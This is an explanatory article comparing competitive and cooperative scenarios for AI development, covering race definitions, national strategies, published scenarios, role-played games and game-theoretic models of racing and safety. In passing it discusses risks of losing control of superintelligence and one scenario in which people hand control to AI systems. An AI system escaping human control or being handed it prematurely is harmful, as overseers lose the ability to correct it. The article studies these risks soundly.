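# Competitive and Cooperative Scenarios for AI Development

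## What competitive and cooperative AI development mean

In a competitive scenario, states or companies develop artificial intelligence (AI) mainly to get or stay ahead of one another. In a cooperative scenario, they work across borders to share research, costs or benefits, or to limit development together. Real development mixes the two, often inside a single company or ministry, so the scenarios are best seen as the ends of a scale.

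On an ordinary working day in the competitive scenario, a researcher at a large AI company finds a way to train a model with less computing power. She writes it up in a memo that only her team can open. A ministry official in the same country drafts a fast-track visa for foreign AI specialists and checks what a neighbouring government pays them. The company's managers have heard that a foreign rival will release a model next month, so they ask the testing team to finish a week early.

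In the cooperative scenario, the researcher posts her method and code online, and by evening a group in another country has found a mistake in it. The official spends the morning on a call with four other governments, arguing about who pays for a shared computing centre. The managers still want to outsell their rival, but engineers from both companies test each other's models for dangerous abilities before release, and nobody rushes the tests.

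Competition and cooperation in AI development mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer scientific questions and draft contracts, whereas an older system might only have sorted mail. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts gradually as it processes training data. Training is expensive, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without training it again. Many companies therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release the weights for anyone to download and run, a practice known as open weights. These companies may still keep their data and training methods private, so open weights are only one part of open research.

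Once a model's weights are public, rivals can build on them. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) write that the Chinese company DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Llama, a model from the American company Meta, and that Meta reportedly assigned teams of engineers to work out DeepSeek's techniques. *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* (Institute for Security Studies, 2026) puts the American lead over China at about seven months. It describes the United States as ahead in the most advanced closed models, while China is increasingly competitive in open-weight ones.

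### Competition, races and cooperation

Two parties compete when each wants something that the other's success makes harder to get, such as customers, chips or a gifted researcher. A race is the kind of competition in which each side speeds up because it fears the other will reach the goal first. If its rival stopped work tomorrow, a company in a race would lose its main reason to hurry, while one that merely competes might keep the same pace because its customers pay for better models.

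*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also defines racing partly by motive. It uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Under its definition, an actor races to AGI if its decisions about AI are "primarily driven by the goal to speed up" its own work and reach AGI before others. Such an actor therefore prioritizes avoiding rules that would slow its own development and trying to slow everyone else's.

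They add that a race needs a goal state. Countries compare their gross domestic product every year, but "there is no GDP race", because no level of output ends the contest. For AI, they identify the goal state as a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no such finish line, short of one power conquering or permanently disabling the other, because knowledge spreads too fast. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google.

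The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. A race can start even if there is no finish line. If two governments each believe there is one and fear the other will cross it first, both will speed up. Arbel and Tokson themselves warn that talk of a race may lead people to act in ways that create one.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a small mathematical model to show how firms can compete without racing. Two firms each choose a speed of development, from zero (a pause) to one (the maximum, which the paper calls racing, whatever the motive). Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, so the firms are always competitors. Safety research advances at a steady rate below the maximum speed. Whenever the more capable firm is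 ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is high enough, developing at maximum speed is no longer an equilibrium for the two firms, because at least one of them would earn more by doing something else. They can instead settle into advancing only as fast as safety research does.

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The two firms in the model pace without a contract or goodwill toward each other. Because both hold back, their behavior counts as cooperation in a broad sense, but it would not satisfy a government that wants a commitment it can verify.

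"Arms race" is a narrower term than "race", and writers on AI often use it loosely. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more nations, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic politics. Normal growth was 4 to 5 percent a year in real terms, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and may reach 25. Scharre found nothing like this in AI. One outside estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget.

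The Pentagon's later requests for AI money look more dramatic, rising from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 history of race talk. They grew by around 30 percent a year. But Wallace's test concerns total military spending, of which these sums are a tiny share. The gap between $5 billion and $800 million for neighbouring years also suggests there is little agreement on what to count as AI spending, because AI, like electricity, goes into almost everything.

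Scharre preferred to speak of a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer leave others less safe, so they respond in kind. He gave the example of automated weapons. If one army lets machines decide faster than people can, its opponents feel pressure to do the same, and both may end up with less control over a war, even without a surge in spending.

Parties cooperate when they adjust what they do so that each gets something it could not get alone. They need not be friends, and they can cooperate on a single matter. Transformer noted that in May 2026 the American and Chinese governments were considering official discussions about AI while remaining rivals in nearly everything else to do with it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) looks for topics narrow enough for such rivals. It grades each candidate by four dangers: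 joint work might advance the most capable AI everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets, or allow sabotage. Shared technical protocols are rated favorably because the parties can limit themselves to what all of them already know. Shared computing infrastructure is riskier because a partner could divert it to harmful projects or plant a hidden weakness in it.

### Who competes and who cooperates

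Researchers compete and cooperate with one another, as do companies, states, and blocs of states such as the European Union or a military alliance. Researchers compete for posts and credit but write papers together. Companies compete for customers and staff but share an interest in avoiding accidents. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described how competitive pressure can weaken each company's incentive to be careful, even where all would gain if all were careful. Economists call this a collective action problem.

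Researchers may cooperate while their governments compete. Scholars from Tsinghua University in Beijing and Shanghai Jiao Tong University co-wrote the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025). By then the United States had been restricting China's access to advanced chips for more than two years.

Members of a bloc can also cooperate to compete with those outside it. In 2024 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, described an "entente strategy" in which allied countries would develop AI quickly together while keeping key chips from their rivals. Laboratories in the allied countries would see this as cooperation, but a Chinese laboratory would have good reason to see it as the start of a race.

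China shows why company ambitions and state policy need to be considered separately. Transformer reported that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI, but the government's main blueprint for the technology, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The claim that China is racing to AGI may therefore describe some companies' ambitions fairly but state policy poorly. Transformer's article draws on research by critics of that claim, and a policy document does not reveal everything a government is doing. Still, the absence of AGI from the main plan is hard to reconcile with the idea that the state puts AGI first.

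Even those who agree that there is an AI race disagree about how many races there are. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two, one among roughly five companies and another between the two superpowers. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, also describes two but divides them by country. It argues that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, and that every other state is too dependent on foreign technology to join that contest and can only choose which kind of dependence to manage. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, described many competitions in the slides for his talk *AGI* (2019), including those for talent, markets and military uses, with different and changing leaders.

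### The marks of each scenario

Three features mark the competitive picture:

- Closed research is research whose methods, data, models or results outsiders cannot see.
- Talent attraction is the effort of governments to bring AI researchers into their country with visas, grants or tax breaks.
- A parochial application is a use of AI that a state or company chooses because it serves itself, whatever the use does for everyone else; monitoring a population to keep a government in power is an example.

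Two features mark the cooperative picture:

- Cross-border collaboration is joint work by people or institutions in different countries, from a co-written paper to a shared laboratory.
- A global public good is something people in all countries can use, and one person's use leaves no less of it for others, as with a published method for testing whether a model is safe.

None of the five is enough on its own to show whether an action is competitive or cooperative. A company may withhold a result because it would help someone build a weapon, and a government may support open weights in the hope that the world will come to depend on its technology. Classifying an action requires looking at both its motive and its effect in each case.

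### The origin of the contrast, 2017 to 2018

The contrast between competitive and cooperative AI development took its present form within about two years. In March 2017 Canada announced the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018) describes as the first fully funded national AI strategy. Eighteen countries followed with strategies of various forms. Canada's plan, worth C$125 million, already combined competition and cooperation. Its first objective, recorded by the British innovation network KTN (2020), was to attract and retain outstanding researchers, but it also called for international research activities and a global conversation about what AI would mean for society.

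China's State Council published its own plan in 2017. Transformer describes the plan's aim as becoming "a world leader" in AI by 2030, while *Killer Apps* (2019), Scharre's essay on the dangers of an AI arms race, uses the phrase "the global leader". Only "the" implies that there can be just one leader, so the choice of article affects how threatening the plan sounds in English. Also in 2017, Vladimir Putin declared that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world".

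Commentators soon treated the strategies as part of one contest. Dutton opened another survey of them, *An Overview of National AI Strategies*, by saying that the race for global leadership had "officially begun". But he listed ethics, skills, standards and digital infrastructure among their contents, and a country can improve most of these without making any other worse off.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, written in November 2017 and published in February 2018, Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual race. They granted that the narrative had a real basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and states were announcing ambitious goals. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and governance, or that conflict would become more likely. They also looked for alternatives to the race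 narrative that would encourage collaboration.

Two episodes illustrate the distinction. In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "Manhattan Project" for AGI and said his company would need billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In the summer of 2025, the White House released a plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. The rhetoric alone weakened the case for caution in China, whether or not anyone had sped up development.

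In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Thilo Hagendorff wrote that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely. He may be right that the harm is much the same either way, but the remedies differ. Politicians and executives can drop a misleading story on their own, whereas a real race continues until each side has some reason to believe that the other will slow down too.

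In a 2018 essay, *Why working together is the only way to reap the benefits*, the business-school academics Esposito and Tse argued against national AI strategies as such. They accepted that the first country to succeed would probably capture most of AI's value, but questioned whether a national approach was necessary or even wise. They pointed out that data naturally crosses borders, and that a country that refuses to share data sets may end up with algorithms biased towards its own population. Proprietary chips could hold back innovation everywhere. National programmes were competing for the same few specialists while the largest firms drove up the cost of hiring them. In their view, barriers to trade and immigration would cost a country more in the long run, because the largest gains would go to those with access to global data flows.

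The concession about the first country is a problem for the essay's argument. A government that expects the winner to take most of the value has a strong reason to work alone, unless sharing would leave it with more than it could expect from trying to win. The essay estimates neither amount. It ends by calling for superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to be a global public good, but does not explain how a country that developed it first could be induced to share it.

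In late 2026 President Donald Trump still speaks of a race ("WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"), but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Amodei called for pacing AI development in September and that the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support.

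## Published scenarios and what they can show

A scenario describes how the future might unfold if certain assumptions hold. Its author starts at or near the present and works out who would do what, and what would follow. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to strategists such as Herman Kahn, who used it in the 1960s at RAND, an American research institute. It later became popular in business after scenarios helped Shell come through the 1973 oil crisis better than other oil companies. Planners use scenarios to prepare for events that are plausible but not likely.

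Forecasters, planners and advocates all write scenarios, and readers should test each kind differently. A forecaster states how probable something is, and others can check the record later. A planner sets out what somebody ought to do, and an advocate wants readers to support a particular choice. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast with two endings, a slowdown and a race, and its stated goal is "predictive accuracy". In July 2026 much the same team, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, which is "a recommendation, not a prediction". It would not be a false forecast if Washington and Beijing never made the deal it describes, but it would be a bad plan if no two governments could ever accept such a deal.

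### The main published scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is advocacy in the form of two scenarios. The company expects AI that can transform economies to have arrived by 2028, and describes two versions of that year. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models and the gap is growing. American policymakers have tightened their controls on chip exports, stopped Chinese laboratories from copying American models and promoted American AI abroad. In the other, they have failed to act or have loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China is winning foreign customers with cheap AI while adopting it quickly at home and in its armed forces. Anthropic prefers the first scenario because it believes democracies should set the rules for AI, and it recommends policies to bring it about.

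Both versions are competitive, and neither includes an agreement to slow down, although Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and expects a large lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing. It also warns that a close race would push laboratories on both sides to release models faster and with fewer safety checks. It proposes that the United States get far enough ahead to have "breathing room".

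Anthropic sells frontier models and would gain from weaker Chinese competition, but readers can check some of its evidence. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which found that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These figures help readers judge whether China can catch up, but not how Beijing would react if it could not.

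*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible reaction in a scenario called Mushroom Cloud Computing. China watches the American lead grow while export controls deny it advanced chips. Its leaders fear permanent decline and take radical action, perhaps by threatening to seize Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's chips. The scenario is close to the 2028 that Anthropic prefers, except in how Beijing responds. Anthropic expects an "overwhelming AI advantage" to deter aggression. Pavel and colleagues compare China to Japan in 1941, which attacked Pearl Harbor rather than accept decline under American sanctions. They add that China, unlike Japan then, has nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy, either of which might hold it back. The scenario illustrates how a commanding lead could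 lead to war, but neither source estimates how likely that is.

Mushroom Cloud Computing is one of eight futures in the RAND report. The report arranges them in a grid by whether one actor leads the development of AGI or several race closely, and by whether the United States gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose it, or development stops. RAND drafted the scenarios from existing literature, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers, former policymakers and other experts, and then revised them. It chose the futures for their impact rather than their likelihood and attached no dates.

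The most useful part of the report is the set of assumptions given after each story. In the Wild Frontier, for example, companies, criminals and small states all have AGI, which requires AGI to be cheap and easy to build. In Cold War 2, the United States and China develop roughly equal systems and crowd out everyone else, which requires AGI to stay expensive. Someone who follows the cost of training can therefore tell which story is becoming more plausible.

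The grid has little room for cooperation between rivals. In the future most favourable to democracies, American allies cooperate with one another. In the Corked Bottle, an AI accident frightens governments into a treaty that restricts AGI and lets inspectors monitor data centres. The United States and China sign it, but both cheat. None of the eight scenarios includes a treaty that holds or shows the two countries working together and both gaining. Two outcomes considered while the report was being prepared came closer. The New Renaissance, in which strict controls on AGI lead to a flowering of science, was shown to interviewees but left out of the final eight. An outcome in which both powers gain on the rest of the world was folded into others, on the grounds that one side usually benefits more.

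*AI 2040* is about such a treaty. In the story, the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It calls for a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026), with companies in several countries continuing to develop AI slowly and safely. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal in which the two countries regulate frontier AI jointly, so that neither has to worry about the other cutting corners. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, people eventually hand control to the AI systems, once they are certain that the systems share their aims. Many readers who like the slowdown may not like this handover.

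Each work's treatment of research secrecy depends on the future it considers. Anthropic wants to keep Chinese laboratories away from American models. It accuses them of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the models' answers and train imitations on them, a practice known as distillation. Its policy combines secrecy toward China with collaboration among American laboratories, which would share information about these attacks. Openness helps cause the disorder in Pavel and colleagues' Wild Frontier scenario, where some developers release powerful models and thieves steal others. A verified slowdown needs some openness, since each government must learn enough about the other's work to know that it is keeping its word. Planned Obsolescence adds that with shared research "we could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

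Anthropic recommends surprisingly little on attracting researchers. It expects the best to go wherever the most advanced AI is being developed, and it says that China's world-class researchers lack only chips. Pavel and colleagues give recruitment more weight. Their favourable scenario for democracies assumes that the United States keeps attracting leading researchers, probably through deliberate policy.

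| | Anthropic | Pavel and colleagues | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Persuade American policymakers | Prepare policymakers for extreme outcomes | Recommend a course of action |
| Horizon | 2028 | No fixed date | 2040 |
| Futures | A large American lead, or near parity with China | Eight, from American dominance to war | A slow path to superintelligence under joint regulation |
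| Deciding choices | American export controls, action against distillation, promotion of American AI | Export controls, alliances, treaties, whether a trailing power attacks | A verified slowdown by the United States and China |
| Research secrecy | Keep Chinese laboratories away from American models | Open release spreads power; state control concentrates it | Enough openness for each side to check the other |
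| Who does the research | Top talent gathers in the leading country | Varies; American leadership depends on recruitment | Companies in several countries |
| Main uses of AI | Medicine and growth, or repression and cyberattacks | Military power, surveillance, science | Wealth for the general population |
| Type of scenario | Competitive | Mostly competitive | Cooperative |

In *AI 2040*, governments agree to limit AI progress and the production of robots, yet the average person's real wealth still rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, partly through a "Citizen's Dividend", according to a footnote. If that is even roughly right, a slowdown would leave plenty of wealth to share, but each government could also gain a lot by cheating on the agreement.

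### Evidence from role-played games

A written scenario's author decides what everyone does, but in a game the players make some of those decisions and may surprise the designer. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about the development of "radically transformative AI", which the game's designers compare in importance to farming and the steam engine. Two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, and it may keep either choice secret. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done. A facilitator then works out the results, sometimes with dice. Any team that builds the most advanced system must roll to find out whether the system is safe.

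Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Five games, with 20 to 60 players each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Existing groups arranged the other 38, usually with 8 to 12 players. Seven of these were for university courses, seven for think tanks or other non-profits, four for AI companies and two for insurers. At least 39 of the 43 included some players who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance.

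The study gives frequencies in words rather than counts, so readers cannot calculate a rate of cooperation. When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. In most games, governments competed through companies they funded or otherwise backed, and in a large minority they competed directly. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. In almost every game, the facilitator gave the team about to deploy radically transformative AI an explicit chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team took it.

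Players did better when they stopped AI development earlier. Pausing before anyone reached AGI often prevented a catastrophe, though the paper concedes that such caution may be less realistic. Deals drafted in the last minutes of a game usually failed, while years of trust-building and strict verification gave the best chance of a good ending.

The side in second place often decided how a game ended. In quite a few games it attacked the leader, typically through a cyber operation, to stop the leader from finishing first. Players feared that the winner would permanently impose its values on everyone. The authors came to think that an agreement letting each state keep its own form of government was critical to avoiding such attacks. They found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust in existing agreements. In about a third of the most recent games, China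 invaded Taiwan, mainly for its chip factories.

The companies raced even though all their research was public, so openness is not a sure sign of cooperation. Secrecy also caused problems. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the games, and some teams discovered only near the end that a rival had stolen everything they had built.

Much of this, however, came from the game's design. The three facilitators helped create the game, ran it, and then wrote up their own impressions, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They designed the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Their finding that governments fell behind therefore partly reflects those rules. They list 21 games in Britain, seven in the United States, eight entirely online and none in China. The players who portrayed China as careful and consistent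 were mostly Europeans and Americans, and the facilitators doubt that players' confidence in a role made them accurate.

The players' refusal to delay deployment is harder to dismiss, because the facilitators asked them directly and many of them already knew about the dangers. But if they had waited, they might have lost a game they had spent hours on, and going ahead could not hurt anyone. A real cabinet would have more to lose whether it waited or deployed.

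*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a newer RAND exercise in which players acted as officials advising an American president. Participants first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company declared that it had crossed the threshold to AGI and asked for government support. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese work or speed up American work, while those who put safety first were willing to give up some advantage for an "entente" with China. Participants also took more aggressive positions if they thought that being the first country to reach AGI would bring an advantage.

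The script included a Chinese crash programme, so the exercise cannot show whether China would start one. It does show how people with the same intelligence reports can recommend opposite policies. Their recommendations depended largely on whether they believed the race had a finish line. Arbel and Tokson disagree on this point with those who expect a decisive advantage.

Some governments have begun to take part in such exercises. Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day workshop with the think tank CIGI in spring 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary but urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios. That is a strong recommendation to base on one day's work, even if the danger is real.

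### How far to trust a scenario

A scenario's writer chooses where the story can branch, and readers may not notice a missing branch. One reader commented on the announcement of *AI 2040* that the story seems to depend on political leaders adopting the AI safety community's worldview by 2028. The reader also could not find a version in which the American government simply takes over the AI companies. That omission matters because governments in Intelligence Rising often tried to nationalise companies or partner with them near the end of a game. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, has since discussed with Lawfare why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it.

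Each added step makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. Yet people often judge a detailed story more probable than a less detailed version of the same story, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

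The title of *AI 2027* caused a related misunderstanding. In November 2025 its authors added a note explaining that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive. When they published, 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year, which is not the same as their median. The most likely year can still have a probability well below half.

Games can change beliefs in the same way. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw large shifts in players' beliefs about AI, and found that play often worked better than abstract discussion. The researchers' own fear of a war over AI grew significantly as they ran the games. Players may well have learned something true, such as how much depends on cybersecurity. But the wars in the games came from role-play, dice and the facilitators' judgement, which are weak evidence of how likely a real war is.

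Scenario writers have answers to these objections. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned planners not to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". They argue that a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparation, and that an extreme scenario can help with that preparation even if it is unlikely. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, offers five scenarios, from a new slump in AI to an explosion in its abilities, so that policymakers can test a policy against all of them. This answer works only if the scenarios vary enough, and Anthropic's two do not, because both depend mainly on how firmly Washington acts against China.

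The AI Futures Project defends its use of detail, saying it wanted to work through its plan step by step instead of relying on abstractions "like doom or utopia". Detail helps because anyone who describes how the United States and China would cooperate, rather than just agreeing that they should, soon has to explain who inspects what. The project identified several ways its plan could fail, including a treaty that falls through and verification technology that takes longer than expected to develop. According to hardlyworking1, it accepts that slow progress on verification would make the plan riskier and more expensive. The *AI 2027* team also offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which is a sensible way to find branches the team missed.

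Scenario writers can also point to their record. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander writes that *AI 2027* predicted the rapid rise of coding agents, AI systems that write software largely on their own, in early 2026. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge, but the prediction was specific and anyone could check it. The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI advance faster than they expected it to, then found that the faster pace was closer to reality. These successes mostly concern the speed of the technology. They are a weaker guide to how Washington and Beijing will respond, and those decisions mainly determine whether a scenario is competitive or cooperative.

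## When rivals race and when they hold back

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A game lists the players, their options, and each player's payoff for every outcome, a number showing how much that player values it. Two choices form an equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can last without anyone enforcing it, even when both players would prefer a different outcome.

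### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to race or to cooperate by holding back. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend heavily and skip safety tests without gaining on each other. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 1, although both would have preferred 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not help, because each company would gain by breaking its promise.

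Now suppose that a company racing alone might cause a disaster that hits both, which cuts its payoff from 4 to 2. If a company expects its rival to cooperate, it should cooperate too, since 3 is more than 2. If it expects its rival to race, it should still race. Both cooperating and both racing are therefore equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone.

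| Payoff to the first company | Rival cooperates | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| It races (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 1 |
| It races (stag hunt) | 2 | 1 |

In the stag hunt, a company's best choice depends on the probability, p, that its rival will cooperate. Cooperating is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Cooperating is the better choice when 3p is greater than 1 + p, which happens when p is above one half. A company that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to cooperate should cooperate too, but at 40 percent it should race. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 1 + 3p, always one more than cooperating, so a company does better by racing however likely its rival is to cooperate.

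Many arguments for racing assume the prisoner's dilemma. The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* summarizes the usual reasoning as that we would like to stop, but somebody worse would then build it. The post disputes that AI has this structure. Babic and Wong (2026), two philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, also dispute it in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. They think competition between countries looks more like a stag hunt. They compare the usual picture of a race to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. They argue that AI is different because one country's use of a model does not prevent another from using it. For example, DeepSeek lets anyone run its models. In their stag hunt, the reward for cooperating is partly profit from trade and partly avoiding shared mistakes, such as an escalation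 that begins when one side overestimates the other.

Whether a contest between two countries is a stag hunt depends on the payoffs, above all on whether racing alone is worth less than cooperating. Being able to use the same model does not make it one. A government that wants military superiority may value racing alone at far more than 3. Katzke and Futerman (2024) address this harder case, accepting that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that, on those assumptions, a race would raise the risk of a great-power war, losing control of the technology and undermining liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

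Their conclusion holds only if officials share their view of the danger. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. Those officials would see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, whatever its true payoffs.

### How costly a disaster has to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when one game turns into the other. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. If either state loses control of a superintelligence, both lose C, measured on the same scale. Based on surveys of AI researchers, they give a racing state that wins a 15 percent chance of causing this disaster, and a pausing state no chance. Racing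 improves a state's chance of winning, but less when σ, the uncertainty about the technology, is high.

Take two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) and σ = 0.1. A state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82 percent of the time. The paper's formulas then give two thresholds:

- When C is below about 1.6, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both race.
- When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state should do whatever the other does, as in a stag hunt.
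- When C is above 8.9, pausing is better even against a rival that races, so neither state has to trust the other.

Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then buys a smaller advantage.

A gap in capability creates a fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. If one state leads by 0.2 on the model's scale and σ is 0.1, then for any C between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses and the laggard races. By pausing, the leader gives up part of its lead, which makes the laggard's chance of winning high enough to justify racing. The leader still wins about 62 percent of the time.

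The model probably understates what states give up by pausing. It gives each of two pausing states a 50 percent chance of winning superintelligence, as though both had kept developing it with perfect care, but under a real moratorium neither would get it for the time being. The model also depends on what governments believe C to be. To show that the perceived value of C is rising, Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley summit, and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is good evidence that worry has spread, but it does not show how much national advantage any government would give up to avoid the danger.

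Two RAND reports also examine the boundary between the games. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines both games in one model that allows for profits earned on the way to AGI and for different beliefs about when it will arrive. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

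### Safety, the number of rivals and what they know

Companies choose not only whether to race but also how careful to be. Roussel and colleagues credit the first formal model of this second choice to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

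A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, lowering safety by a small amount, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, where s is the safety level and e is enmity, so the expected gain is εse/μ. Lowering safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n with n teams, so the expected loss is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en). With two teams, enmity of 1 and μ of 1.5, safety is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. With five teams, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. Safety falls because a team in a crowded field will probably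 lose, in which case the risks it took don't cause a disaster.

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 1.5, they produce these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
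| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

A team that learns it is weak skips precautions, since that is its best chance of winning. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind. In this model, teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Once they know their own, learning their rivals' can raise or lower the danger. In the last row, where enmity is lower, teams are slightly safer knowing every team's capability than knowing only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With many teams, the winner is then likely to be a strong one, which has little reason to skip precautions.

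The teams choose once and cannot react to one another, which is a serious limitation. A real company that sees its rival cut corners can respond the following month, and fear of that response may keep the rival careful.

### Pacing without an agreement

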